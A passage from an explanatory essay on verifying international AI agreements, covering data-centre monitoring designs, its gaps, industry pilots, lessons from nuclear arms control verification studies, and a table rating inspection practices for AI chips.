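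Checking records is also much cheaper than taking chips apart. If 300 randomly chosen records all pass, the monitor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are false, and it can repeat this every day without destroying anything. As with the chips, this assumes that a false record always fails the check.

The design has several gaps:

- **Hidden data centres.** A reader of the forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected that the monitor must still know where all the chips are. Cankaya agreed, and considers this more a political problem than a technical one.
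- **Other ways out.** A host might send results out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but 125 characters of text could get out every second.
- **Training.** A large training run can involve a whole data centre, whose chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. The monitor would need either a very large perimeter or much faster taps inside it.
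- **The checking cluster.** The monitor's computers there would handle the host's models and customer data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter, so the cluster would need stricter protection than the AI servers.

Cankaya and colleagues add that tapping the outside connection is meant to stop the host from getting the results of a secret computation out, though it doesn't directly prevent the computation itself.

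### From the workshop to the first tests

At a two-day workshop in Berkeley initiated by the Future of Life Institute, about 40 researchers and representatives of companies and non-profits planned how to verify AI agreements. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed to pursue separate devices that could be added to existing data centres, with a small cluster for checking the host's claims. The approach was meant to work between great powers without requiring trust in either side's chips.

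The participants rejected mutually trusted chips as a basis for the design, but they weren't rival teams who had examined a chip and failed to agree on it. Cankaya also reports that China had essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties, so it is unclear whether Chinese engineers would prefer this approach.

Cankaya supports the approach by claiming that nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. This is a bit harsh, because the American instrument of 2000, AVNG and the British and Norwegian information barrier were demonstrations, and no government had to decide whether to rely on them under a treaty. But all three were far simpler than an AI chip, and authentication remained difficult for each, so Cankaya is probably right to look for a way around the problem.

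Companies have begun testing some of the parts. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, describes a test on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. An independent team will try to defeat the system using a plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. That is a better test of security than Springfields, where nobody was trying to cheat, though it uses far fewer chips than a data centre with 100,000.

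### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear history

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those governments had already managed in nuclear arms control.

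The record is encouraging, but it can't include violations that nobody discovered. Baker's conclusion also depends on engineers first developing secure, private and affordable ways to check AI hardware.

His advice to start with an incomplete system is more immediately useful. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Governments could likewise begin by counting chips and comparing sales records, as long as the agreement lets them add stronger measures later.

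At a research event organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* In agreements between two countries, the parties carried out inspections themselves 95 percent of the time. Agreements among many countries used an international body about 47 percent of the time, and these bodies relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did.

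One proposal is for a new international inspectorate for AI that would mainly monitor data such as electricity use, chip exports and voluntary reports from companies, and would visit sites when something looked wrong. Anomalies would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. This seems sensible, but much of the data would come from the host country or its companies, so the inspectorate would have the same authentication problem as the IAEA.

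They also see limits to the comparison. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997. Recruiting experts would also be hard, because inspectors at international agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while some senior AI engineers earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The researchers attribute the high scores mainly to political symmetry, since both superpowers had the same reasons and ability to demand strict inspections. They expect deep access to be much harder to get for AI. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty allowed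 rather than whether anyone could trust the instruments. The pattern still fits the earlier cases, because reciprocity helped at Votkinsk and the IAEA could not offer Iran any.

Daley is more sceptical, accepting nuclear arms control as a source of methods but doubting that governments have the same reasons to cooperate on AI. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could win, whereas a country that expects a lasting advantage from leading in AI has little reason to accept monitoring. He also describes a vicious circle. A host that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

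Daley cites the test-ban talks of early 1963 as an example of how political the standard of proof can be. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed the inspections.

CargoScan shows that governments can sometimes escape this circle, because the two sides agreed on exactly which strips of a missile the Americans could see. But an X-ray image has a fixed amount of detail, while better AI could extract more information from old chip reports. This is another reason to prefer the Glass Perimeter, whose monitor stores only hashes and short results, over a system that sends the monitor detailed readings from every chip.

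The ratings below are for AI chips that a commercial vendor has already sold:

| Practice | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed equipment list | Usable with changes | It has to limit what leaves the chip, because nobody can ban extra functions on a general-purpose processor |
| Documentation before use | Usable with changes | Both sides can check firmware after each update, but not billions of transistors |
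| Host purchase and teardown | Usable with changes | Buying chips is easy, but the host will probably miss a well-hidden function |
| Random selection to find chips the host altered | Directly usable | A large hidden training run requires many altered chips |
| Random selection to find a vendor's hidden function | Unsuited | Every chip has the same function |
| Joint seals and storage | Usable with changes | They suit spare chips and small devices; running servers also need cameras or guards |
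| Small, jointly built device | Usable with changes | It can compare results and supervise faster chips, but is too slow to do their work |
| Parallel measurement by each side's device | Usable with changes | Each side can trust its own device, but both can receive the same false input |
| Copying data near its source | Usable with changes | It works for outside connections, but traffic between chips is much heavier |
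| Rules for faults and disputes | Directly usable | They need no new technology, though the parties must agree on who investigates |
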